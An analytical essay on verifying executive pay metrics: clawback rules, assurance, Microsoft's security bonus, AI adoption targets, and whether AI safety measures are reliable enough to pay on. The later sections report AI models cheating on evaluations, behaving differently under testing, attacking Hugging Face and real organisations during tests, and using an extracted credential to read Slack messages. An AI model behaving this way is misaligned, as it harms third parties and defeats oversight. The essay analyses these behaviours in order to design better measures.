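For the pay it covers, the SEC's 2022 clawback rule requires a listed company that has to correct a material error in its accounts to recover the excess that executives received over the previous three financial years. Executives must return the money even if they had nothing to do with the error, because the SEC reasoned that it belonged to the shareholders all along. The three years run back from the day the board concluded, or reasonably should have concluded, that the company needed to restate its accounts, so the board can't shift the period by delaying its decision.

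But the rule covers only pay that depends at least partly on a financial reporting measure, which includes the share price. The SEC gives the example of an award with 60% of the target amount tied to revenue and 40% to the number of new stores. If the award paid $1m and the corrected revenue misses the goal, the company has to recover $600,000. It does not have to recover the other $400,000 under the rule, even if someone fabricated half the stores. Crowe's *Accounting restatement* lists other pay outside the rule, including bonuses for completing a merger and discretionary bonuses based on subjective standards.

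When the SEC asked for comments, the International Corporate Governance Network, an investor body, wanted ESG measures included. FedEx supported leaving non-financial measures out. The American Bar Association's commenters made the best practical argument for a narrow rule: nobody can recalculate a subjective award by formula. That applies to a score for "leadership on safety" but not to an injury bonus, since anyone with the payout scale and the corrected injury count can easily calculate the overpayment.

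It is harder to decide what should trigger the recovery of pay. A restatement of accounts is a formal event with a legal definition, but companies routinely correct injury counts and emissions figures without any such formal process. A rule for pay tied to non-financial targets would need an equivalent trigger, perhaps a material correction to a figure that a practitioner had already assured, because without assurance there would be no agreed figure to correct.

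The SEC worried that gaps in its clawback rule could encourage companies to move pay into the categories left out, which include pay tied to non-financial targets. There is little sign that companies adopted such targets for this reason, since most of the growth in ESG pay came before the rule took effect and the American retreat from such pay came after. Companies are free to write broader clawback policies, and a board that pays on a safety measure has an obvious reason to do so.

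### The UK's wider test

Under the 2024 UK Corporate Governance Code, which applies to financial years from 2025, directors' contracts or other pay documents should allow the company to recover pay (clawback) and to withhold pay the executive has not yet received (malus). The company chooses the circumstances in which it can use these powers, so it can include a wrong emissions figure. In each annual report, the company should describe those circumstances, state how long it can use the powers and why it chose that period, and disclose whether it used them in the past year.

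The Code is also softer than the American rule because companies can depart from it if they explain why, and even those that follow it decide for themselves whether to recover anything. A US board must act on an accounting error, but a UK board can have a good clause covering false safety data and never use it. The yearly disclosure is meant to make failing to use the clause awkward.

A separate provision, which applies from 2026, may do more to make the figures reliable. Under it, boards are expected to declare whether their material controls were effective at the year-end, including operational, reporting and financial controls. If a fifth of the chief executive's bonus depends on the injury register, the board would find it hard to justify treating the controls over that register as immaterial.

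UK company law requires the financial auditor to report on part of the remuneration report, including the tables showing directors' total pay and the performance results behind it. Companies label these tables "audited". The auditor's opinion is that the company prepared them properly under the Companies Act, but a reader could easily mistake this for a conclusion that a performance figure, such as an injury count, is right.

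### From the assured figure to the paid one

At Unilever, assurance covered some of the figures behind the "Sustainability Progress Index" but not the index score used to set pay. The index carried a quarter of the weight in the company's 2021–2023 share award. PwC gave limited assurance on selected sustainability figures that Unilever published, but two board committees set the score by judgement after looking at a range of results.

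ASML's auditor performs agreed-upon procedures on the reported pay results but gives no conclusion. The best arrangement would have the auditor give a conclusion on the exact figure that enters the pay formula.

Adjustments are the main reason this seldom happens. A practitioner might sign off on emissions for the whole company in February, and in March the committee might remove from the total a plant that flooded or a business that joined halfway through the year. Each adjustment may be fair, but nobody outside the company has seen the final number that sets the bonus. A short reconciliation would solve most of this problem. It would start with the assured figure, list each adjustment with its size and reason, and end with the figure used for pay. The practitioner could then check the arithmetic and leave the committee to defend the reasons.

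Companies rarely have to disclose in their remuneration reports who checked a non-financial result, so it is hard to count how many obtain assurance on the results that determine pay. Surveys by the International Federation of Accountants have found that most of the world's largest companies obtain some assurance on sustainability information, mostly at the limited level, but these findings don't show whether the assured information includes those results.

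### Whether assured figures are better

Ballou, Chen and colleagues (2018) found in *Corporate Social Responsibility Assurance and Reporting Quality* that companies with assurance corrected figures in their earlier sustainability reports more often than companies without it. Practitioners probably find mistakes that would otherwise have stayed in the record, much as the reform in Gujarat made reported pollution rise. But careful companies may also both hire practitioners and correct their own errors, and the data can't fully separate the two explanations.

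Companies often correct a figure only after they have paid a bonus based on it. If a company discovers in 2027 that it overstated its 2025 emissions, the cut it reported and rewarded for 2026 was too large. Few practitioners examine the starting year as carefully as the latest one, although an error in either has nearly the same effect on the percentage cut.

Clients choose their own practitioners, a weakness also seen in Gujarat. Sustainability assurance has a second weakness that financial audit lacks, because the client often chooses which figures the practitioner examines. A company can have its electricity use assured but leave out the injury rate that determines the bonus, and the report will still carry a respectable firm's signature. The first thing to read in an assurance report is therefore the list of figures it covers.

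### What internal audit can add

Internal auditors can do several things that would be expensive for an outside firm. They are there all year, so they can visit a plant mid-year and check the injury register while people still remember the injuries. They know which managers keep private spreadsheets. They can also test a new measure for a year before the committee ties pay to it, which would expose most of the problems with its definition while nobody's pay depends on the result.

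The weakness of internal auditors is that they work for the company, and the executive whose bonus they are checking may influence their budget and careers. It helps if they report to the board's audit committee and that committee appoints their head. ISAE 3000 lets an outside practitioner use internal auditors' work after judging their objectivity and competence, so good internal work can make reasonable assurance affordable. The outside practitioner remains responsible for the conclusion.

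Internal auditors also need to examine how someone could raise each measure in the pay plan without doing the work, and whether anyone is doing so. Those at Wells Fargo never examined this. A compensation committee can ask them to do so in writing.

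## What technology and AI companies put in executive pay plans

Auditors can check an injury register or a fuel invoice, but cybersecurity is harder to quantify. Microsoft made it a separate part of executives' bonuses in July 2024 and leaves the scoring to its directors' judgement. Some companies also pay executives for work on artificial intelligence, but nearly always for adopting or selling it rather than making it safe.

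### How security entered Microsoft's bonuses

In mid-2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. A few months later, a Russian intelligence group guessed the password of an old test account at Microsoft and used the account to reach senior leaders' mailboxes.

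In April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that examined major incidents for the US government, reported that Microsoft could have prevented the 2023 intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate. In May, Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress with its security plans.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also asked for a smaller bonus for the year to June 2024, and received $5.2m instead of about $10.7m. His total pay that year was still $79.1m, according to GeekWire (2025). The article describes the new security category as part of an effort to appease regulators and lawmakers.

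### A tenth of the bonus

Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) describes how the new category worked in its first year, fiscal 2025 (ended June 2025). Financial results determined 70% of Nadella's bonus. The other 30% depended on three equally weighted "operational" categories, each scored from 0% to 200%. The company merged its older product and customer categories to make room for security.

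Nadella's salary was $2.5m, according to *Microsoft-Aktie dreht auf*, an article on the German site finanzen.net. His target bonus was 300% of that, or $7.5m. The payments in the table are calculated from that target.

| Category | Weight | Score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial results | 70% | 117% | $6,142,500 |
| Security | 10% | 140% | $1,050,000 |
| Product, customers and stakeholders | 10% | 160% | $1,200,000 |
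| Culture | 10% | 155% | $1,162,500 |
| Whole bonus | 100% | 127.4% | $9,555,000 |

The three operational scores average 151.67%. Weighting that average at 30% and the 117% score at 70% gives a combined score of 127.4%. Multiplying $7.5m by 127.4% gives $9,555,000, the bonus Microsoft reported.

Nadella therefore earned $1.05m for security, or about 1.1% of his total pay of $96.5m. A score of 100% would have paid $750,000, so the directors' view that he had done better than expected added $300,000, or 0.3% of his total pay. A score of zero would have cost him all $1.05m, which is less than a fifth of what he had voluntarily given up the year before.

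Microsoft's other top executives had a larger share of their bonus at stake, because the operational categories determined half of it. If the three categories had equal weight for them too, security made up a sixth of the bonus. For Amy Hood, the finance chief, that would be about $417,000 at target, or 1.8% of her target pay of $23m. Microsoft published only an overall operational score for these executives. The finance chief, the president and the head of the commercial business all received 156.67%, although they do very different jobs. The committee may have judged them equally good, but identical scores give each of them little reason to think their own work on security made a difference.

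### What outsiders can check

Anyone with the proxy statement can recalculate the financial score. The plan's revenue figure was $289.18bn, against a threshold of $273.20bn and a target of $290.64bn. Microsoft's numbers fit a scale that pays 50% at the threshold, 100% at the target and 200% at the maximum:

revenue payout = 50 + 50 × (289.18 − 273.20) / (290.64 − 273.20) = 95.81%

Operating income was $128.84bn, against a target of $122.75bn and a maximum of $138.70bn:

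operating income payout = 100 + 100 × (128.84 − 122.75) / (138.70 − 122.75) = 138.18%

The average of the two is 117%. Both figures are adjusted versions of numbers in the audited accounts, and Microsoft describes the adjustments.

Nothing similar can be done for the 140% on security, which the proxy statement supports with a list of achievements. According to the list, Nadella "spearheaded" the Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft's company-wide security programme, which used the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers. The list reports "quantifiable progress" on all six parts of the programme but gives no figures for that progress. It also credits Nadella with starting a security programme for European governments, working with officials on emerging threats and helping more than 700 rural US hospitals.

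Most of these are activities rather than results. A reader learns how many engineers worked on security but not whether breaking in has become harder. The list also gives no earlier figures or targets, so outsiders can't tell what would have earned 100% or 180%.

The independent directors set the score, working with the compensation committee. They considered the views of Microsoft's senior executives and Nadella's evaluation of his own performance. The proxy statement's account of the score mentions no outside check. The panel whose criticism led to the pay category could not check the score, because the Department of Homeland Security had dismissed its members in January 2025.

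An annual bonus also can't easily account for a weakness that nobody has yet exploited. In July 2025, days after the fiscal year ended, attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves. The flaws had been in the product during the year for which Nadella scored 140%. Boards can't solve this problem by waiting for every weakness to surface, because they would then never pay a bonus.

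The board could publish a few figures that measure protection directly, such as the share of staff accounts with phishing-resistant logins or how quickly engineers repair serious flaws. An auditor could check both against system records. The directors could use their judgement for the rest and explain how much it changed the score. A simple count of intrusions wouldn't be a good measure, since a company that improves its monitoring will find more of them.

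The bonus probably did little to cause the security work. Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, months before it announced the pay change, and a chief executive is unlikely to redirect 34,000 engineers for $1.05m. The risk of losing government customers seems a more likely reason. The pay category may still have helped, because managers throughout the company could see from it that the board would ask about security every year.

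### Nadella's pay in 2026

Microsoft's proxy statement of October 2026 put Nadella's pay for fiscal 2026 at $90.6m, about 6% less than the year before. His cash bonus rose from $9.56m to $10.3m, according to Seattle Times figures in Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?* (2026), although Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft nominates Stripe’s Collison to its board and trims Nadella’s pay*, relays a report that a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue had pulled the bonus down. His share awards fell from $84.2m to $77.5m, which more than accounts for the drop in total pay.

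The report may have confused the bonus with the shares. In the 2025 plan, Xbox revenue was one of four growth measures in the share award, weighted at 15%, but it affected the bonus only as a small part of company-wide revenue. The fall in share awards doesn't necessarily mean Nadella performed worse, because Microsoft reports an estimate of what the awards are worth when the board sets their targets, and that estimate depends partly on the share price.

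If his target bonus was still $7.5m, his $10.3m bonus was about 137% of target, up from 127.4%. His security score can't be worked out from the total. With the same 10% weight and 200% cap as in 2025, he could have received at most $1.5m for security, or 1.7% of his total pay.

### Paying executives to adopt AI

Outside Microsoft, companies that mention AI in their pay plans mostly do so to promote its use. *AI in Incentive Plans* (Haggerty, 2026) reports a review by the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer of about 2,500 proxy statements filed in 2026. The review found AI in the executive incentives of 58 companies, just over 2%. Only 12% of those, or about seven companies, had an explicit AI measure. Another 60% included AI in a broader goal, such as modernising the company's technology, and 28% considered it when judging an executive's individual performance.

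Most of the 58 rewarded adoption, training or reorganisation, and only a few paid for revenue or profit from AI. Batish and Gordon collected named examples in *AI as a Performance Metric* for Equilar, which sells data on executive pay.

| Company | What the AI target rewards | Place in the pay plan |
|---|---|---|
| Qorvo, chips | Exploring and deploying AI tools to raise productivity | 20% of a long-term award |
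| Juniper Networks, network equipment | Winning business from AI, especially in data centres | 10% of the annual bonus |
| Recursion, drug research | Leading the use of data and AI in the field | About 16.7% of the annual bonus |
| Cognizant, technology services | Developing generative AI | Part of the annual bonus |
| Ralph Lauren, clothing | Executives' knowledge and use of AI | Modifier planned for fiscal 2026 |

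Qorvo measures its AI goal over one year even though the goal is part of a long-term award. Batish and Gordon see this as a sign that AI targets are hard to set several years ahead.

Ralph Lauren's AI modifier was due to replace one based on citizenship and sustainability. An industrial company in Haggerty's review also replaced an ESG component of its bonus with a measure of AI adoption worth roughly 5%. As American companies drop ESG targets, some are therefore adopting AI targets in their place, which are no easier to verify. The goal "Lead the data and AI revolution", for example, is at least as vague as the diversity goals that companies have been removing.

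Adoption is also easy to game. Suppose a company pays its executives if 80% of staff use an AI assistant every week. Managers could tell everyone to open it on Monday morning, and an auditor would still find the usage log accurate. Haggerty warns that a deployment measure can reward companies for introducing tools that nobody meaningfully uses, and suggests that committees rely on judgement if they can't measure the results credibly.

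A few companies in the review mention responsible use of AI. One judges an executive partly on setting guidelines for AI and managing its risks. A financial services company includes AI governance among the milestones of a multi-year plan, and a life sciences company combines governance with training and adoption. Haggerty doesn't name these companies or say how much pay depends on governance alone.

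Such goals may be useful, but they are modest. An executive can meet a target to write guidelines as soon as they are written, and an auditor can confirm that they exist without learning whether anyone follows them. These goals also apply to companies that use AI rather than develop it. A clothing company that adopts a poor AI tool mostly wastes its own money, but a company that releases a dangerous model can harm people who never bought anything from it.

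### What the leading AI developers disclose

Public records show no executive pay target based on the safety of AI models at Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. At Microsoft, which develops AI and sells OpenAI's models, AI safety appears only in the directors' written assessments. In scoring Nadella on culture, the directors credited him with promoting "responsible AI innovation and diffusion" and with five other achievements, such as recycling servers and supporting education. If the six counted equally, the AI item would be worth about $194,000, or 0.2% of his pay, and part of that would be for spreading AI more widely.

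For 2022, Alphabet, which owns Google and Google DeepMind, offered several senior executives up to $2m each for progress on social and environmental goals. Share awards are far larger. The three-year package that Alphabet gave its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in 2026 was reportedly worth up to $692m. Its performance conditions are based on Alphabet's share return and the value of two subsidiaries, Waymo (driverless cars) and Wing (drone delivery). Safety could affect the Waymo part indirectly, since a series of fatal crashes would make Waymo less valuable.

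Meta's Mark Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 and no bonus, so he has no bonus to tie to a target. But the company once based other employees' bonuses partly on something close to safety. In 2019, when it was still called Facebook, it considered progress on "major social issues", including harmful content, when setting those bonuses. As at Microsoft, the assessment relied on judgement.

OpenAI and Anthropic developed as private companies, which don't have to file proxy statements. Either could have a safety bonus that outsiders don't know about. A company that offers its shares to the public in the United States generally has to describe its top executives' pay in the prospectus, so outsiders would learn more from a stock market listing.

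OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in the company, and its restructuring in October 2025 didn't give him any. A safety bonus could therefore be large compared with the rest of his pay from OpenAI, although he also has investments in companies that do business with it. Many of his colleagues do own shares. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6bn of shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $500bn.

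Anthropic has tried to influence decisions by means other than bonuses. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of its directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge weakens their personal motive to raise the share price, but a founder who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want it higher.

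xAI belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk's best-documented pay plan is at Tesla, where shareholders approved an award in November 2025 that could be worth about $1 trillion. Its product targets include delivering a million humanoid robots and putting a million robotaxis into service, but not how many accidents they have. Like the AI targets in Batish and Gordon's examples, they reward deployment.

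### Why shares can outweigh a safety bonus

Nadella's target share award for fiscal 2025 was $50m, compared with a $750,000 payment tied to security. The number of shares he receives depends on Microsoft's revenue growth over three years and on how its shareholder return ranks against the rest of the S&P 500. Between the 60th and 80th percentiles, each percentile adds 2.5% of the award, or $1.25m at the original share price if Microsoft exactly meets its revenue targets. Moving up one percentile, which means overtaking about five companies, would therefore earn him more than his entire security payment.

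Security may also compete with the growth measures. Growth in Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and growth in its other commercial cloud services each carry 35% of the weight. In 2025, in the range where Azure's result fell, an extra percentage point of growth added about $390,000 to this award before any adjustment for shareholder return, more than the $300,000 difference between a security score of 140% and one of 100%. The year's growth also counted towards two earlier awards. An executive deciding whether engineers should repair old login systems or build new cloud services would therefore have a financial reason to favour the new services, even with the security bonus.

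The share price affects Nadella's pay even without the performance conditions. If he has three awards of this size running at once, a 1% change in the share price changes their total value by $1.5m, as much as his pay would differ between a security score of zero and the maximum.

Paying executives in shares can still encourage security if investors punish failures, but they barely punished Microsoft. The company disclosed both intrusions and received the review board's criticism during fiscal 2024, and its share price rose by about 30% that year. Some of the harm fell on government departments whose officials had their email read. The share price might have risen further without the intrusions, but executives would hardly have noticed the difference in the value of their shares.

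The imbalance is much greater for a founder. Suppose a founder owns 1% of an AI company worth $1 trillion, a stake of $10bn. Releasing a model without three more months of testing would raise the company's value by 2%, but would carry a 1% chance of a disaster that does $5 trillion of damage and bankrupts the company.

| | Gain from early release | Expected loss from a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | $200m | $100m |
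| All shareholders | $20bn | $10bn |
| Society | $20bn | $50bn |

As in the refinery example, shareholders bear only part of the damage, so they gain on average from early release even though society loses. A safety bonus would have to exceed $100m to make waiting worthwhile for the founder, nearly a hundred times what Nadella earned for security. Even if she planned to give away 80% of her wealth and cared only about the money she kept, it would have to exceed $20m.

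These numbers are invented, and a founder may care about many things besides money. She might also expect a disaster to bring lawsuits, prison or new laws that would end her career. But a board that wants pay to matter in such a decision would have to attach safety conditions to shares as well as to the bonus. If a serious security failure cancelled a tenth of a $50m share award, for example, the executive would lose $5m, close to what Nadella gave up in 2024. Founders who already own their shares outright would be harder to influence this way, because the board can't cancel those shares.

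## Whether AI safety measures are good enough to pay on

If a board wants a serious safety failure to cancel $5m of an executive's shares, it needs a measure reliable enough to base that decision on. AI developers already produce many figures about safety. The table lists the ones a compensation committee is most likely to consider.

| Measure | Who produces it | Outcome it stands for | How it could improve while safety did not |
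|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests, such as whether a model can break into computers | The developer, sometimes outside testers | How much harm the model could do | Testers put less effort into finding out what the model can do |
| Alignment tests, such as whether a model stays within its instructions | The developer, sometimes outside testers | How often the model will act against people's wishes | The developer trains the model on similar tests, or picks easier ones |
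| Rate of blocked misuse | The developer's monitoring staff | How much harm people do with the model | Monitors overlook more attempts, or block more harmless requests |
| Number of incidents | The developer, victims, journalists | Harm and near misses | Staff look for fewer incidents or report fewer |
| Time to fix known faults | The developer's engineers | How long people stay exposed to a fault | Engineers record faults late or leave the hard ones open |
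| Share of releases with required safety work finished | The staff who approve releases | The chance of releasing a dangerous model | The company shortens the list of required work |
| Money or computing power spent on safety | The finance and computing departments | Effort put into safety | Managers relabel ordinary work as safety work |

Safety tests look like the most attractive measure to tie pay to, because they produce a score before anyone gets hurt, but they can produce very different scores for the same model.

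### One model, several scores

In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these figures robust. A bonus that depended on keeping the time horizon below 100 hours would have been paid if cheating counted as failure or was left out, but not if it counted as success.

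The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined in cybersecurity tests also cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder.

The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the second set-up even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the standard set-up at maximum effort. Many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard set-up. A committee that relied on those reports would have credited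 the new model with a gain that came partly from the software.

Tests can also become useless within a single bonus year. In February 2026, OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*). By July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken and withdrew its recommendation (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). A three-year award based on either test would have needed a new measure within the first year.

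These tests measure ability, not safety, but safety tests also rely on a set of tasks, software that runs the model, and a grader, any of which can be faulty. OpenAI warns that flawed tests can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

Developers don't have the same incentive, however, to find the faults in tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's puzzlingly low scores and found that two settings were holding the model back. Developers have good reason to investigate a disappointing score on a test of ability. But a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is good news, and an executive whose bonus depends on it has little reason to ask whether the settings were wrong.

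### Safety tests that disagree

Safety tests have already produced conflicting results for OpenAI's model Astra. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) in an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would attack a system it had no permission to touch. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time and Astra 0.0%. But UK AISI reported on 28 September that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software other people use, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be right because the tests put the models in different situations. But an executive's bonus for improvement would have been the maximum under OpenAI's test and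 zero under UK AISI's.

A small change in the instructions can matter as much as the choice of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes an earlier account of UK AISI's work. In that account, Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 runs (a 12% failure rate) when the instructions left internet access unclear, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out.

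The measured success rate also depends on how many attempts attackers get. OpenAI's internal tests found that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide malicious instructions in outside content such as web pages. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the security firm Gray Swan put attackers' success rate at 8.5%. Gray Swan allowed 15 attempts per scenario. If each attempt independently had the 0.21% chance of success implied by OpenAI's figure, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be about 3.1%. Repeated attempts therefore explain part of the gap, and different attacks probably explain much of the rest.

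Some tests favour a new model because of how developers choose the questions. OpenAI built its main set of challenging prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each give a bad answer to 2% of hard requests, but to different ones. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second 100%, though they are equally safe. OpenAI's test isn't that extreme, and the company warns that the test's error rates don't represent ordinary use. But a committee that paid for improvement on such a test would be paying partly for how OpenAI chose the questions.

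Scores are also difficult to compare between years. OpenAI says scores from its earlier safety reports are generally not comparable with the latest ones, because it changes its policies, graders and test questions. It updated some of Astra's alignment tests within three weeks of release. A company can solve this by running the old and new models on the same version of the test, as OpenAI does in its tables, and basing pay only on that comparison.

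Finally, models may behave differently when tested than in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage and saw little misbehaviour in one of its main tests. Partly because Astra might have behaved differently under testing, Apollo said that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Recording the test results accurately would not solve this problem.

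### What blocked misuse leaves out

A company can count the harmful requests its systems blocked, but it can calculate a block rate only from the attempts it detected. Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts to misuse a model in a year. The monitors detect 600 and block 570, so the company reports that it blocked 95%, although it stopped only 57% of all attempts. The next year, the monitors get worse, detecting 400 of another 1,000 attempts and blocking 392. The reported rate rises to 98%, although the company stopped only 39% of all attempts.

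Deliberate attacks by outside testers avoid this problem, because the testers know how many attempts they made. The attacks also need to be new. OpenAI's fixed set of "jailbreaks", prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules, consisted of attacks designed to beat earlier models, and the company says those models' lower scores were therefore expected. To test whether Astra could also resist unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

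A model can also block every attack by refusing nearly every request, so a target for blocking misuse should be paired with a measure of how often the model refuses harmless requests. OpenAI already measures both.

### Disasters too rare to count

A committee could ignore tests and pay executives for a year without a disaster. Suppose a careful AI company has a 2% chance of a disaster each year and a careless one has an 8% chance. The last column of the table shows how confident a board should be that its company is the careful one, if it initially considered both equally likely.

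| Years without a disaster | Chance at the careful company | Chance at the careless company | Confidence that the company is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | 52% |
| 3 | 94% | 78% | 55% |
| 10 | 82% | 43% | 65% |

The board would need 47 clean years to be 95% confident that its executive is the careful one. A bonus of $1m for each clean year would pay the careful executive $980,000 a year on average and the careless one $920,000. Cutting the risk of disaster by three quarters would earn an executive only $60,000 more a year.

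A disaster is much more informative than a year without one. If one occurs, the board's confidence that the company is careless should rise from 50% to 80%, because disasters are four times as likely at a careless company as at a careful one. So it makes sense to cancel unvested shares after a disaster, but not to pay a bonus for a year without one. Some careful executives would lose money through bad luck, and they might ask for higher pay in return.

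Smaller failures happen often enough to count. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each redo the last step of 54,218 of its staff's past tasks, while another AI model simulated the computer systems involved. An AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. If the two models were equally prone to such behaviour, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. In one case, Astra extracted a service's secret credential and used it to read Slack messages without asking the user. In another, it bypassed an application's access controls without the user's approval.

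These flags would be a better basis for pay than clean years, provided they reflect the same weaknesses that could lead to a disaster. Injury rates at Texas City did not reflect those weaknesses. The definition of a flag also has to stay fixed. OpenAI recently raised the number of categories it tracks from 6 to 11, which could increase the count even if the models' behaviour didn't change.

Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which is reserved for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. But zero flags in 54,218 tasks is statistically compatible with a true rate of about one in 18,000. A service that handles a million such tasks a day could therefore have about 55 of these events daily, even if the monitor misses nothing.

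### Incidents that someone has to report

Even when incidents happen, it isn't obvious how to count them. In July 2026, UK AISI ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI declared a security incident and catalogued 19 actions, so the same events could count as one, 10 or 19 incidents.

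It is also unclear which company, if either, the incidents should be counted against. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but UK AISI designed the exercise and had switched off Sol's protections against misuse. According to OpenAI, the institute meant the agents to attack only simulated networks but gave them live internet access to download tools. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents tested in this way began attacking real targets. An executive at either company could argue that none of the incidents should count against their company.

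Much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from voluntary disclosure. When UK AISI and a private testing firm reported their cases on 4 August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described them as part of a growing string of disclosures. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar reports. Some disclosures came late. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report. Even an honest internal count at OpenAI would have omitted the attack during those four days, although Hugging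 Face had already made it public.

A target for fewer reported incidents would reward a company for looking less hard for them. Suppose a developer has 20 incidents in a year, finds half of them and reports 10. The next year it has only 16, but better monitoring finds three quarters of them, so it reports 12. The company has become safer, but its count has risen by 20%, much as honest audits raised reported pollution in Gujarat. If it had instead cut its monitoring, had 20 incidents again and found a quarter of them, it would have reported five, and the executive would have earned a bonus for halving the count.

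METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and hiding misbehaviour and had shared the incidents with outsiders, because this suggested the company would also notice something worse. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. A bonus for fewer incidents would discourage the openness that METR found reassuring.

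Even an executive who knows about an incident may keep quiet to protect her bonus if exposure is unlikely, just as she might falsify an injury count. A committee can remove this incentive by leaving the number of incidents out of the bonus formula, so that she loses nothing by reporting one promptly. It can also cancel part of the bonus if the company conceals an incident.

Counts made by outsiders avoid some of these incentives but can be skewed by press coverage. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, monitors AI incidents and hazards using news reports, so a company that attracts more coverage will probably have more entries. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) lists the launch of Astra because of what the model might do, although nobody had reported any harm from its deployment.

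### Faults, releases and budgets

The time a company takes to fix known faults is easier to measure than the harm they cause, but the result depends heavily on when the clock starts and stops. UK AISI contained its July incident within about an hour of discovering it. That is a fast response, but it excludes the time the agents were active before the discovery. An engineer can also make the figure look better by investigating a fault for two weeks before recording it, much as the clerks in Phoenix shortened reported waits by changing their start dates.

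An average repair time that counts only completed repairs can leave out the worst fault. If engineers fix nine easy faults in five days each and leave a tenth open for 300 days, the average is five days for completed repairs but 34.5 days with the open fault included.

It can also be hard to tell when a fault in an AI model is fixed. Retraining may stop one version of an attack but not another, and the weakness may return in a later model. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on new models, and a pay measure could count a fault as fixed only after the model passes a similar retest.

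The share of releases with all required safety work finished is one of the few measures an auditor could check from ordinary records. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that can block a new model from internal use, and paused work that did not meet its new safeguards. An auditor could compare the date of each test with the date staff first used the model. But a company could still shorten the list of tests, finish them carelessly, or call a release a "preview" to keep it out of the count.

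A percentage is a poor way to score this measure. A company that releases ten models and finishes the safety work on nine would score a respectable 90%, even if the tenth was the dangerous one.

A spending target is even easier to meet without making anything safer, because an executive can usually just spend more. It is also unclear what counts as safety spending. OpenAI says that checking Astra's use of computer tools for misaligned behaviour carries a "significant compute cost", without giving a figure. Some of that monitoring may also make the product more reliable, so the company could reasonably count all, half or none of it as safety spending.

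A target for safety's share of computing power is also flawed because the share can fall while the amount rises. A company that uses 5% of 100 units for safety one year and 4% of 300 the next has gone from 5 units to 12. A board that wants a minimum level of spending can put it in the budget without paying anyone a bonus to comply.

### When a better score proves less harm

Few of these measures guarantee anything about the outcome. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, work out when a measure could. They study platforms that recommend content and must keep a safety score below a limit. Such a platform can show the same harmful post with a different caption or wording that the scoring software rates as safer, which is an instance of Goodhart's law.

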